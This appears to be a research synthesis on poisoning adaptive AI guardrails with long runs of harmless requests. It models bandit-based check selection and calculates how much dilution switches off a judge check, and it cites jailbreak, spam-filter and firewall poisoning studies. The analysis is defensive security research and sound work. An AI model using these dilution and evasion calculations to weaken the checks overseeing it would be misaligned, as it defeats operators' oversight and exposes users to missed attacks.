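# Whether Sustained Benign-Looking Requests Can Degrade an Adaptive Guardrail: Poisoning, Reward Floors, Mandatory Checks and Drift-Triggered Resets

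## How a guardrail learns from the requests it handles

A guardrail is a component that inspects an AI system's requests, outputs or actions and allows, blocks or escalates them. It sits outside the model it protects, so an operator can adjust or replace it without changing the model. Many guardrails stay fixed after release, but an adaptive guardrail's checks, thresholds, rules or weights change in response to traffic or feedback. A few of the users who send that traffic are attackers, and one of them might be able to weaken the guardrail with a long run of individually harmless requests.

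*SelfGrader* (2026) gives the usual description of the simplest kind of guardrail, which reads a request $P$, computes a safety score $s(P)$, and blocks the request if $s(P)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The sender of a blocked request gets a stock reply, and the model behind the guardrail never processes the request. Larger guardrails combine several such tests, called checks. A check can be a pattern match, a small trained classifier, or a judge, which is a second language model that reads the request and returns a verdict.

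### Why guardrails skip checks, and why they go stale

Running every check on every request makes users wait and costs the operator money. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of checks on 450 requests, of which 255 contained prompt injections (instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page). A rule-based scanner took 0.1 seconds for the whole set and missed 65% of the attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, missed 12% and took 656 seconds, or about 1.5 seconds a call. A small classifier did better than GPT-4o in one category, where it missed none of the attacks and GPT-4o missed 21%. An operator can therefore gain from choosing checks well, and one with a lot of traffic has a reason to let software choose them.

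The other reason to let a guardrail adapt is that attacks change. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and disguised each one using three known methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, blocked 72% of the plain prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised versions, depending on the method. This was a small test of one guardrail, but a fall from 72% to 12% is far too large to be sampling noise.

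Drift, a change over time in the distribution of the data a system sees, is a slower version of the same problem. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month without updating it afterward. The detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months because the mix of incoming prompts changed, even though the correct label for any given prompt stayed the same. The data are three years old and attack methods have changed since, but that doesn't suggest drift has become milder. *DARWIN* (2026), which trains an attacker and a guardrail against each other, is also motivated by the weakness of guardrails that stay fixed after deployment.

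Drift is also hard to notice. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% raises no error, because nobody supplies the correct labels in real time. The operator may find out days or weeks later from an offline evaluation.

### Three places where traffic can change a guardrail

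Traffic can change which checks run. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system built at NVIDIA that holds several safety models, each with an initial weight of 1. During learning, every model gives a verdict on each request. The system picks one model at random, in proportion to the weights, and acts on its verdict. It then receives feedback on the correct answer and multiplies each model's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that model's loss on the request and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the experiment's $\eta$ of 0.05, a model that incurs a loss of 1 on fourteen requests in a row keeps about half its weight.

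Ghosh and colleagues want the feedback to come from a human compliance team, but they used GPT-4 instead in their experiment. They consider it infeasible to run all the models all the time, so AEGIS uses feedback during a short adaptation phase to determine which model is best, then runs only that model for a much longer phase before adapting again. This counts as online learning, but a request can change the weights only if it arrives during an adaptation phase.

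Traffic can also change a guardrail's threshold or the baseline it compares new requests against. In a research design by Leong, a monitor keeps a sliding window of a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores and compares it with a reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions). A second layer adapts online only if the gap passes an alarm level. It then reweights its calibration data to resemble the new traffic, which changes which requests it flags as uncertain. The reference sample stays fixed. Leong tested these parts separately, never as one deployed pipeline, and the reweighting step collapsed without warning for three of the four classifiers. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a related framework that pairs several drift monitors with selective updates to a toxicity model.

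Requests can also affect a guardrail in a third way, through the examples, rules or memory it learns from. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on past traffic, using its own verdicts as labels, with no human labelling after the first month. Misses fell from 4% for the fixed detector to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1% of benign requests. The method learns between releases, and it works because widely shared jailbreaks change slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's. They also assumed that the attacker does not know the detector exists. Other pipelines learn from traffic or user reports too. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production guardrail that is updated in rounds from live traffic. *LiSA* (2026) leaves its base guardrail fixed and periodically refreshes a memory built from user reports.

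AdaptiveGuard, the system that Yang and colleagues proposed after their LlamaGuard test, learns from examples too, but does so prompt by prompt while in service. It is a small classifier, built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, with a novelty detector attached. For each prompt $x$ the detector takes the classifier's internal representation $f(x)$ and measures its distance from the centre of the safe training prompts and from the centre of the unsafe ones:

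$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^T \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the training prompts spread around the centres. A prompt counts as unlike the training data if even the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The system runs a small update only on such prompts, using LoRA, a method that trains a few added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

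On ten jailbreak types, the novelty detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.1%. The classifier then needed a median of two updates to reach its best block rate on a new attack type, though the hardest type took 38. LlamaGuard needed a median of four under the same procedure. The classifier kept an F1 score of about 85% on ordinary prompts. In another run, Yang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on all ten attack types in sequence, and it blocked every held-out example. However, they tested each type right after training on it, so this doesn't show that the model could still block the earlier types after later updates.

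Each update used a single prompt, so two prompts were typically enough to change the guardrail's behaviour towards a whole class of attack. Such fast learning is impressive but slightly alarming, because the experiment used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified for updates, and live traffic would also include ordinary prompts flagged by mistake. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, or 3.5%. If the same rates held in traffic where 1% of requests are attacks, roughly four in five flagged prompts would be ordinary. This estimate is rough because two thirds of the "ordinary" test prompts were plainly worded unsafe requests, and harmless prompts might be flagged more or less often. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of updates on such a mixture.

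### Learning when a check is worth its cost

A guardrail with two checks shows how software could learn which checks to run. A lightweight check runs on every request, and the guardrail can also call a judge, which uses more resources. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prevalence (share of requests that are attacks) | 1% |
| Attacks that the cheap check catches | 60% |
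| Remaining attacks that the judge catches | 75%, or 30% of all attacks |
| Harm from a missed attack | 10 units |
| Cost of one judge call | 0.01 units |

Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are attacks. The cheap check catches 60 of them and the judge 30 of the other 40, so 10 get through. The judge has prevented 300 units of harm, and 10,000 calls have cost 100 units. Per request, its net value is

$$0.01 \times 0.30 \times 10 - 0.01 = 0.02.$$

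The judge is therefore worth running at this prevalence, but on a harmless request it prevents nothing and its value is −0.01. The calculation includes the cost of a judge call even when the cheap check has already caught the attack, which makes almost no difference. It doesn't count harmless users blocked by mistake.

The guardrail doesn't have this table when it goes live, so it has to learn whether the judge is worth running. The standard tool for this is a bandit, a learning rule that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only from the reward of the option it picked. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts learns about a machine only by playing it. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists many uses of bandits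 around language models, including selecting models, tools and prompts. In the running example, the options are "run the judge" and "skip it", and the reward is the harm the judge prevented minus the cost of running it. Skipping earns 0. Running the judge earns 9.99 when it catches an attack that the cheap check missed, and −0.01 otherwise.

The learner summarises its experience of each option as a running average. After the $n$-th reward $r_n$ it updates the old average $\bar r_{n-1}$ by

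$$\bar r_n = \bar r_{n-1} + \frac{r_n - \bar r_{n-1}}{n}.$$

If 1,000 judge calls have averaged a reward of 0.02, one more harmless request lowers the average to about 0.01997, while one more caught attack raises it to about 0.030. A single catch thus offsets more than 300 harmless requests. Some learners replace $1/n$ with a fixed fraction, so old rewards fade, recent traffic counts for more than in a plain average, and the average can follow drift.

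A learner that always took the option with the higher average would almost certainly abandon the judge after one call, because that call would return −0.01, which is less than the 0 for skipping. It would never correct this mistake, since skipping the judge gives it no information about what the judge would have caught. Making more calls before choosing helps less than one might expect. The judge makes a useful catch on 3 requests in 1,000, so after 200 calls there is still a 55% chance that the learner has seen only losses, even without an attack. Bandit rules therefore explore, meaning that they sometimes try an option that currently looks worse to learn more about it. The crudest way is to pick an option at random a small share of the time.

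The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. A common form of the total is $\bar r + c\sqrt{\ln t / n}$, where $\bar r$ is the option's average reward, $t$ counts all decisions so far, $n$ counts the times the learner has tried this option, and $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. An option with few trials has a large bonus, so the learner returns to it. As trials accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the average. If the learner stops using the judge, the judge's bonus rises again, but only as $\sqrt{\ln t}$, so the learner may not try it again for a long time.

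Thompson sampling explores randomly instead. For each option, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the true average reward. At each decision, it draws one value from every distribution and picks the option with the highest value. A judge with a poor but uncertain record is still picked sometimes. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow, and a judge that looks clearly worse than skipping is rarely picked.

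A contextual bandit also uses a description of the request. It estimates how the judge's reward depends on features such as the request's topic, length or score from a lightweight check, rather than keeping a single average for the judge. It can then learn to call the judge on long pasted documents but not on questions about the weather. This makes its choices more precise, but each estimate relies on similar requests, which may be a small part of the traffic.

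SCOUT, the system that Zhang and colleagues built on their timing comparison, chooses checks for each request but does not learn from the requests it handles after deployment. For each request, it finds the ten most similar of 400 stored examples and looks up how each detector did on them. A small language model then predicts which of the lightweight detectors will classify the request correctly. Those detectors run and vote, and if the vote is too close, SCOUT normally calls the judge. On the 450-request benchmark, SCOUT let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 11.8% for a judge running on every request, and took 40% less time, but it passed only 92.8% of benign requests, compared with 97.9% for the judge. The stored examples, the predictor and the routing rule stay fixed after deployment, so one request has no effect on how SCOUT treats the next. An attacker could still look for requests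 that the router sends to the wrong detector, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, but could not change the router's behavior by sending it harmless traffic.

*Steering Frozen LLMs* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents CCLUB, a contextual bandit that learns from the requests it handles. It chooses among 90 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, so it steers the model's answers rather than choosing checks. Two evaluator models score each answer for usefulness $u$ and safety $s$, and the reward is $wu + (1-w)s$, where the operator sets $w$. CCLUB groups queries by meaning and by safety-related features, and picks prompts with a UCB rule. It pools evidence from two groups only while they look alike on both scores. A warm start from old logs can reduce uninformed exploration. After deployment, live traffic changes the estimated value of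 every prompt in every group, and also which groups share evidence. The model, the evaluators and the list of prompts stay fixed.

In tests on 6,000 queries from public safety datasets, CCLUB earned 10.98% more reward than the best method that did not group queries, and its average shortfall from the ideal choice was 14.42% smaller. Against the strongest competing method, which did group queries, both margins were about 5%. These gains are modest, and they come from a simulated stream in which no one tried to mislead the learner. The paper's impact statement lists adversarial manipulation of the routing policy among the risks of adapting online, and recommends cautious initialisation, a varied pool of evaluators and continuous monitoring.

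## What the attacker can do, what it costs and what it achieves

The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary user, or someone who runs several ordinary accounts. They can send any request the service accepts as input and see whether it answers or refuses, but they cannot edit the guardrail's rewards, logs or weights. Each request they use to influence the guardrail is harmless on its own, so even a perfect judge would pass it. Later the attacker sends a real attack, and the preparation has worked if the guardrail passes an attack it would otherwise have stopped.

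Much of the theory of attacks on bandits assumes an attacker who can alter rewards directly, but the attacker here can only alter the traffic. In the running example, each harmless request that the judge reads adds a reward of −0.01 to the judge's record. That reward is correct, so an audit for falsified records would find nothing.

### Where the attack fits among attacks on learning systems

In 2006 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later extended. It has three axes:

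- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the system learns, through its training data. An exploratory attack exploits mistakes the system already makes.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful input through. An availability attack denies service, usually by getting legitimate input blocked.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class.

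Sending a long run of harmless requests to weaken a guardrail is a causative attack, usually on integrity. The disguised prompts that got past LlamaGuard were exploratory attacks, because they did not change the classifier. The poisoning is indiscriminate if it reduces checking for everyone. Against a contextual bandit, it can be closer to targeted, since the attacker can try to reduce checking for only one kind of request.

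One of Barreno and colleagues' hypothetical cases resembles this threat. A spammer wants a new message to pass a filter that retrains periodically, so they first send innocent messages containing many of the same words. The filter learns to treat those words as normal, and the spammer then sends the new message. The main difficulty is getting the filter to retrain on the innocent messages in time. Dilution, which means making attacks rarer in the learner's data, is easier for the attacker in one respect, because the harmless requests need not resemble the later attack if the learner keeps a single average for all traffic.

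An attacker's requests can change AdaptiveGuard only if its novelty detector flags them for training. Ming and colleagues point out that the detector may not flag harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic. It would also ignore most of a poisoner's harmless requests, but if it flagged them as often as it flagged ordinary prompts in AdaptiveGuard's own test, 1,000 of them would lead to about 35 updates.

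### Too little checking, or too much

The attacker's more direct goal is to make the guardrail check less, so that a later attack passes. The attacker can also try to make it block or escalate so much that its operators loosen it. Barreno and colleagues describe this second approach for email, where a spammer who gets enough legitimate mail filtered out can expect the user to switch off the filter and then see the spam.

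A small amount of training data can cause this kind of over-blocking. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. Barreno and colleagues report that, with about 1,000 training messages, the filter correctly passed 97% of legitimate mail without an attack, but only 66% when about ten of those messages (1%) were stuffed with the contents of an English dictionary. The experiment shows how fragile a learner can be, but the attack was much cruder and more visible than sending harmless requests. Its messages were labelled as spam in training, and no one would mistake them for ordinary mail.

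An attacker limited to harmless requests could send borderline ones, which are legitimate but tend to trigger guardrails. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 such prompts by hand and compared them with 1,000 general chat prompts. For most of the defences they tested, the share of requests that got through differed greatly between the two sets. One person sending many borderline requests could therefore sharply increase the over-blocking an operator measures on live traffic. Whether the operator would then loosen the guardrail depends on human judgement, which neither study measured.

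Pfister and colleagues also supply a model, D-SEC (the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), that makes both goals easier to state. It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate populations. Each produces sessions, which are sequences of requests in which the sender can react to earlier responses. For a defence $D$, the model measures security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attacker sessions in which the defence blocks every attack. It measures usefulness by the session completion rate, the share of user sessions that finish without a block. The developer chooses $D$ to maximise

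$$V^\lambda(D) = (1-\lambda)\,Q(D) + \lambda\,R(D),$$

where $Q$ is security, $R$ is usefulness, and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much usefulness counts. Poisoning that reduces checking lowers $Q$ directly. Poisoning that causes over-blocking lowers the measured $R$, and a developer following this formula may then choose a looser defence.

D-SEC does not cover poisoning as it stands, because one session has no effect on the defence used in the next. Its "adaptive" defences adapt only within a session, by ending it after a set number of flagged requests. With a limit of three, the strongest combination stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence acting on single requests. A poisoner whose harmless requests raise no flags would never reach the limit. To represent poisoning, the model would need a defence $D_t$ that depends on all the traffic before time $t$, so that an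 attacker's sessions could change how all later users are treated.

### Measuring the damage

With a defence that changes over time, an evaluation has to track the fall in the checking rate, the rise in missed attacks, the number of requests the attacker spent and the time the guardrail takes to recover. The checking rate alone can mislead, because skipping the judge does no harm where the cheap check would have caught the same attacks. In the running example, if the judge runs on a fraction $q$ of requests, chosen without regard to their content, the share of attacks missed is

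$$m(q) = 0.40 - 0.30q.$$

Running the judge on every request leaves 10 attacks in 100 undetected. Running it on half of the requests leaves 25, and never running it leaves 40.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker sends 20,000 harmless requests to get the judge switched off, and it stays off for the next 100,000 requests. At the original prevalence of 1%, those 100,000 include 1,000 attacks, and 300 more of them get through than if the judge had stayed on. That is 15 extra missed attacks for every 1,000 harmless requests the attacker sent. If the guardrail recovered after 10,000 requests instead, the figure would be 1.5, so recovery time matters as much as the size of the fall in detection. Most of the extra missed attacks may also come from other people, in which case a poisoner with only a few attacks to send would mostly be helping them.

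### What the attacker needs to know

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often part of the training data, because they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which concerns a standard type of classifier, goes further and assumes the attacker knows all of the training data. It calls this assumption generally unrealistic, but notes that an attacker could use substitute data drawn from the same distribution.

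The attacker's knowledge made a large difference in the SpamBayes experiments. In one attack, the attacker tried to block a single future email and had to guess which words it would contain. With 1% of the training set contaminated, the filter passed 78% of the target emails when the attacker correctly guessed a tenth of the words, 6% when they guessed half, and none when they guessed all of them.

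How much an attacker gains from knowing how an adaptive guardrail works depends on the guardrail's design. An attacker who knows nothing about it could still affect a learner that keeps one running average, because each harmless request that the judge evaluates lowers the average. Success then depends mainly on how many requests the attacker can send. Knowing the design matters more if the guardrail groups requests by topic or learns only from unusual ones, since most randomly chosen requests would fall in the wrong group or never reach the learner.

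Knowing the guardrail's current state is even more useful to an attacker. AEGIS, the NVIDIA system, learns only during its adaptation phases, so an attacker who knew when one was running could avoid wasting requests at other times. This is hard to tell from the answers alone, because a harmless request gets an answer whether or not the judge ran. Response times might reveal more, since a judge takes much longer than a lightweight check.

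The attacker could also find out by sending a real attack, but if the judge catches it, that single reward can offset the effect of hundreds of harmless requests. An attacker who tests too often could therefore undo their own progress.

### How large a share of the traffic

Kearns and Li proved a general limit in 1993, which Barreno and colleagues summarise. Suppose a learner must keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$, and an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from succeeding if

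$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a permitted error rate of 1%, this is just under 1% of the data. The result is a worst case that assumes the attacker controls the examples completely, and the attacker here has much less control. Under that assumption a small share of the data can be enough, but the result doesn't imply that 1% of harmless traffic will break a guardrail.

*WAPP* (2026) measures the effect of poisoning on a web application firewall, a filter in front of a website that learns from live traffic what legitimate input looks like. For one login field, the firewall trained on clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks. With 0.2% of the training traffic poisoned, it let through between one and two of the ten on average. It let through half at 0.5% and all of them at 1%. It never blocked legitimate requests in this test, so the operator would have had no complaints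 to investigate. A combined defence stopped all the attacks at every poisoning level up to 10%, but it also blocked more than 5% of legitimate requests. An attacker hoping for a looser firewall would want those false blocks.

This is a pilot on very few input fields, and such a firewall is an especially easy target because it learns to permit what it sees. The poisoned requests probably had to resemble the attacks they were meant to let in, which would make the result weaker evidence about harmless traffic. By contrast, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and need realigning after the model changes. Realignment was far less exposed to poisoning than the paper's preregistered predictions had suggested. The poisoned share an attacker needs therefore depends on the particular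 learner, and a figure from one system is a poor guide to another.

### What that share costs

If a service receives $V$ ordinary requests a day, an attacker who wants to supply a share $s$ of the total must send

$$N = \frac{s}{1-s}\,V$$

requests a day. The table gives the daily cost for a hypothetical price of $0.001 per request and a hypothetical limit of 1,000 requests per account per day.

| Ordinary requests per day | To supply 0.5% of traffic | To supply 50% of traffic |
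|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 requests, 1 account, $0.05 | 10,000 requests, 10 accounts, $10 |
| 1 million | about 5,000 requests, 6 accounts, $5 | 1 million requests, 1,000 accounts, $1,000 |
| 100 million | about 500,000 requests, 503 accounts, $500 | 100 million requests, 100,000 accounts, $100,000 |

An attacker can influence a small service with little effort, even if the learner is fairly robust. A large service is harder to influence, but only if its guardrail learns from all its traffic together. If a guardrail on a service with a million daily requests learns separately about a group that makes up 1% of them, an attacker can influence what it learns about that group with the effort shown in the top row.

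An attack must also last longer if the learner averages over a year of traffic, because a year of ordinary requests dilutes the attacker's. A learner that gives old rewards less weight can be degraded by a shorter attack, but it can also recover sooner once the attack stops.

Rate limits raise the number of accounts or days an attacker needs, but they don't prevent a patient attack from many accounts. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, discuss this problem for serverless computing, where a cloud provider runs an application's code on demand and bills the owner for each run. In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone sends requests simply to drive up the bill. Kelly and colleagues calculated that 1,000 machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost the owner about $40,000 in a month, or roughly $0.00003 per request at the prices of the time. The owner pays in their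 scenario, whereas a user of a paid AI service pays for at least part of what they send. A free service is closer to their scenario.

Kelly and colleagues also described an early form of this threat. Some firewalls adjust their limits to the traffic they classify as real. Kelly and colleagues argued that an attacker who increases the load gently could get such a firewall to adapt, establishing "new false normative baselines". They did not test this, and they knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack. The same argument applies to an adaptive guardrail. The main difference is that their attacker wants the system to accept more traffic in order to raise the bill, while an attacker poisoning a guardrail wants the changed baseline itself.

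### Flooding and padded conversations

Flooding a service with requests can look like poisoning from outside, but it works through volume. In Kelly and colleagues' test, one machine triggered more than 130,000 function calls in an hour on an unprotected system, and a limit on requests per source contained the attack. Barreno and colleagues class ordinary denial-of-service attacks as exploratory because they need no influence over training. A flood can overload a resource-intensive check without changing what the guardrail has learned, and the damage mostly ends when the flood does. Poisoning can be much slower, and its effects can outlast the traffic that caused them.

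An attacker can also pad a single conversation with harmless turns before making a harmful request. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, tested this against ReDiR, their defence for AI agents that use tools. Before each action, ReDiR compresses the safety-relevant content of the conversation into an internal representation, which it uses to steer the model. Harmless turns might dilute that representation. Dai and colleagues took 30 harmful tasks, ten each involving files, a terminal and a database, and inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one.

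| Harmless requests added | File tasks: attacks that succeeded | Terminal and database tasks | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10.0% |
| 8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 6.7% |

The overall success rate did not degrade systematically. The file tasks got worse, which is slightly odd because ReDiR had learned from file tasks in training. But a change from zero to three in ten could easily be chance, and adding more harmless requests did not make it larger. The test is too small to rule out a moderate effect on one type of task.

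Even a much larger version would provide no evidence about a guardrail that learns across users. ReDiR's weights stay fixed after deployment, and it computes its representation from the current conversation alone, so eight harmless requests in one conversation have no effect on the next conversation. If a guardrail updates an average shared across users, those eight requests also influence other people's conversations, and their effect can combine with that of thousands of other requests.

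## How harmless traffic lowers the learned value of a check

Each harmless request lowers the judge's average reward only slightly. The figures in the running example determine how many it takes before the learner drops the judge. If a share $p$ of requests are attacks, a judge call prevents $p \times 0.30 \times 10$ units of harm on average and costs 0.01 units, so running the judge is worthwhile only if

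$$p > \frac{0.01}{0.30 \times 10} \approx 0.33\%.$$

This is one useful catch per 1,000 calls, since a catch saves 10 units and 1,000 calls use 10. At the original prevalence of 1%, the judge makes three useful catches per 1,000 calls.

Suppose an attacker adds $r$ harmless requests for every ordinary one. The number of attacks stays the same, but prevalence falls to $1\%/(1+r)$, which is below 0.33% once $r$ exceeds 2. The judge's checks on 10,000 ordinary requests yield a net 200 units. Checking the 20,000 harmless requests added at $r = 2$ subtracts 200 units, which brings the total to zero.

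The same calculation works for any record. If $n$ past calls have averaged a reward of $a$, and $m$ harmless calls each earn $-c$, the new average is

$$\frac{na - mc}{n+m},$$

which is negative when $m > na/c$. Here $a/c$ is 2, so 2,000 harmless requests cancel a record of 1,000 calls, and two million cancel a record of a million. If ordinary traffic continues during the attack, it keeps adding to the judge's credit and the attacker needs more. At four harmless requests per ordinary one, the total rises from $2n$ to $4n$. At exactly two, the average never reaches zero.

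The ratio $a/c$ measures how much dilution a check can withstand. At an attack prevalence of 5% it would be 14, but at 0.4% it would be only 0.2, so one added harmless request for every five ordinary ones would reach that limit. A guardrail that receives few attacks is therefore the easiest to dilute. The ratio also depends on the harm the operator assigns to a missed attack, which is usually a guess. Increasing that figure from 10 units to 100 would raise the ratio at 1% prevalence from 2 to 29.

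These are averages, and catches are rare enough for luck to matter. Each catch offsets 1,000 calls, so three catches in 1,000 calls leave a surplus of 2,000. If the learner drops the judge as soon as the surplus runs out, the chance that ordinary bad luck ever causes this is about $e^{-0.0028u}$ for a surplus of $u$ calls, or 0.4% here. A thousand harmless requests halve the surplus and raise that chance to about 6%, even if the attacker then stops.

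None of the learner's data is false. While the harmless traffic lasts, skipping the judge saves the operator money by the guardrail's own accounting. With three harmless requests per ordinary one, 40,000 judge calls would cost 400 units and prevent 300 units of harm. The learner's estimate is correct for the average request in that stream, but the attacker controls when the stream changes. Once the harmless requests stop, the prevalence of harmful requests returns to 1%, and the next attack arrives while the judge is still off.

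### What forgetting changes

The calculations so far assume that the learner gives old rewards as much weight as new ones. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses two standard ways to reduce the influence of old rewards in a UCB learner. Discounting gives them steadily less weight, and a sliding window keeps only the latest rewards.

Take a simple discounted average with a decay of 0.001 per request. Each new reward $x$ changes the estimate $z$ to $0.999z + 0.001x$. If the estimate starts at 0.02, then after $k$ harmless requests in a row it is

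$$z_k = -0.01 + 0.03 \times 0.999^k.$$

This is negative once $0.999^k$ falls below one third, which takes about 1,100 requests. The formula doesn't include the length of the history, so a judge with a million past useful calls is no safer than one with a few thousand. A sliding window of the latest 1,000 calls is even weaker, because about 670 harmless requests would outweigh the rest.

The run has to be uninterrupted, or nearly so. A single catch adds 0.01 to the discounted estimate, and the attacker may need up to 700 more harmless requests to cancel it. In a steady mixture where the attacker supplies a share $s$ of the traffic, the estimate settles on average at

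$$0.02(1-s) - 0.01s = 0.02 - 0.03s,$$

which is negative only if $s$ exceeds two thirds. That is the same condition as $r > 2$ for the plain average.

Forgetting therefore reduces the number of requests an attacker needs and how long the attack must last, but not the share of traffic they must supply. Their requests must still outnumber those of ordinary users two to one, though perhaps for 1,100 requests rather than millions. This is easy on a small service, but on a large one it requires a sudden burst, which a rate limit has a good chance of catching.

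Fast forgetting is risky even without an attacker. With three catches per 1,000 calls and a decay of 0.001, the estimate dips below zero by chance about once every 11,000 requests. Slower forgetting avoids this but keeps outdated rewards for longer. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window length fully resolves this trade-off for sliding-window UCB, since none achieves the best possible long-run performance across all problems where rewards change at most once.

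### Why the guardrail gets no sign of its mistake

Once the learner skips the judge, attacks that only the judge would have caught are no longer recorded as attacks. Out of 100 attacks, the lightweight check still blocks 60, and the other 40 are logged as ordinary requests. The log therefore shows 60 attacks, all of them blocked. The recorded reward for skipping the judge is 0 every time, which matches the learner's estimate.

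Learning theorists call this apple-tasting feedback, a term that *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) traces to work by Helmbold and colleagues. A learner decides which apples are good but finds out only about those it tastes. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the correct answer only after predicting 1. Here, tasting corresponds to running the judge. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose which case to consider next, but it still gets no feedback after predicting 0, so the learner and its adversary end up with different histories. In the guardrail's case, the attacker knows that a request got through, but the guardrail has no record of an attack.

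The same problem arises in content moderation. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes a moderation system that can remove a post automatically or send it to a human reviewer. The system has to send some uncertain posts for review even when that looks wasteful, because it learns from the reviewers' labels.

A learner's estimates can be biased even if it never abandons an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studied learners that take fewer samples of an option after a bad start. In his example, the true average payoff is zero and the learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more; otherwise it takes only one more. For payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. The bias arises because a low initial average has only one further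 sample to correct it, while a high one has ten.

Denrell proved that the bias appears for any payoff distribution if a better first average always leads to a larger second sample. Giving recent payoffs more weight doesn't remove the bias, but it disappears with enough samples. A dilution attack exploits the bias by deliberately creating a bad start. The learner then gathers little of the evidence that would correct its estimate.

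### How soon each learner tries the judge again

A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the higher average reward, may never try the judge again. Skipping then acts as what *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls a decoy, an option the learner keeps choosing by mistake because the rewards from it never reveal the error.

A longer record before the attack doesn't rule this out. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied a greedy learner that starts with $N_0$ trials of each of two options. They proved that if the options are close enough in value, the chance that the learner never picks the better one again is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so a hundred times more data may reduce that chance only tenfold. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 whose averages aren't close to 0 or 1, so it gives no usable figure for a judge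 that makes three catches in 1,000 calls.

Learners that explore are harder to trap. Dilution also slows as it affects them, because they run the judge less often and so add fewer harmless requests to its record. A guardrail that updates in batches lacks this protection, since it may check thousands of harmless requests before it next changes its behaviour.

The table uses approximate calculations from the running example to compare three rules that update after every request. Each learner starts with a history of 1,000 ordinary judge calls and three catches, and the reward for skipping is fixed at 0 rather than learned. Each then receives only harmless requests until the attacker stops and ordinary traffic returns at 1% prevalence. The UCB learner has an exploration weight of 0.1, and the Thompson learner has an uninformative prior for how often the judge makes a catch.

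| Learner | Harmless requests sent | Share of requests the judge still reads | Median wait for the next catch, in ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,000 | none | never |
| UCB | 5,000 | 2.5% | 22,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 5,000 | 38% | 650 |
| Greedy | 100,000 | none | never |
| UCB | 100,000 | 0.14% | 430,000 |
| Thompson sampling | 100,000 | 1.5% | 17,000 |

After the larger attack, the UCB learner would let through about 1,300 attacks that the judge could have caught, before the judge finally caught one. That one catch would make the learner run the judge on every request again. With the Thompson learner, the next catch comes much sooner but recovery is more gradual, with the judge reading about 3.5% of requests after that catch.

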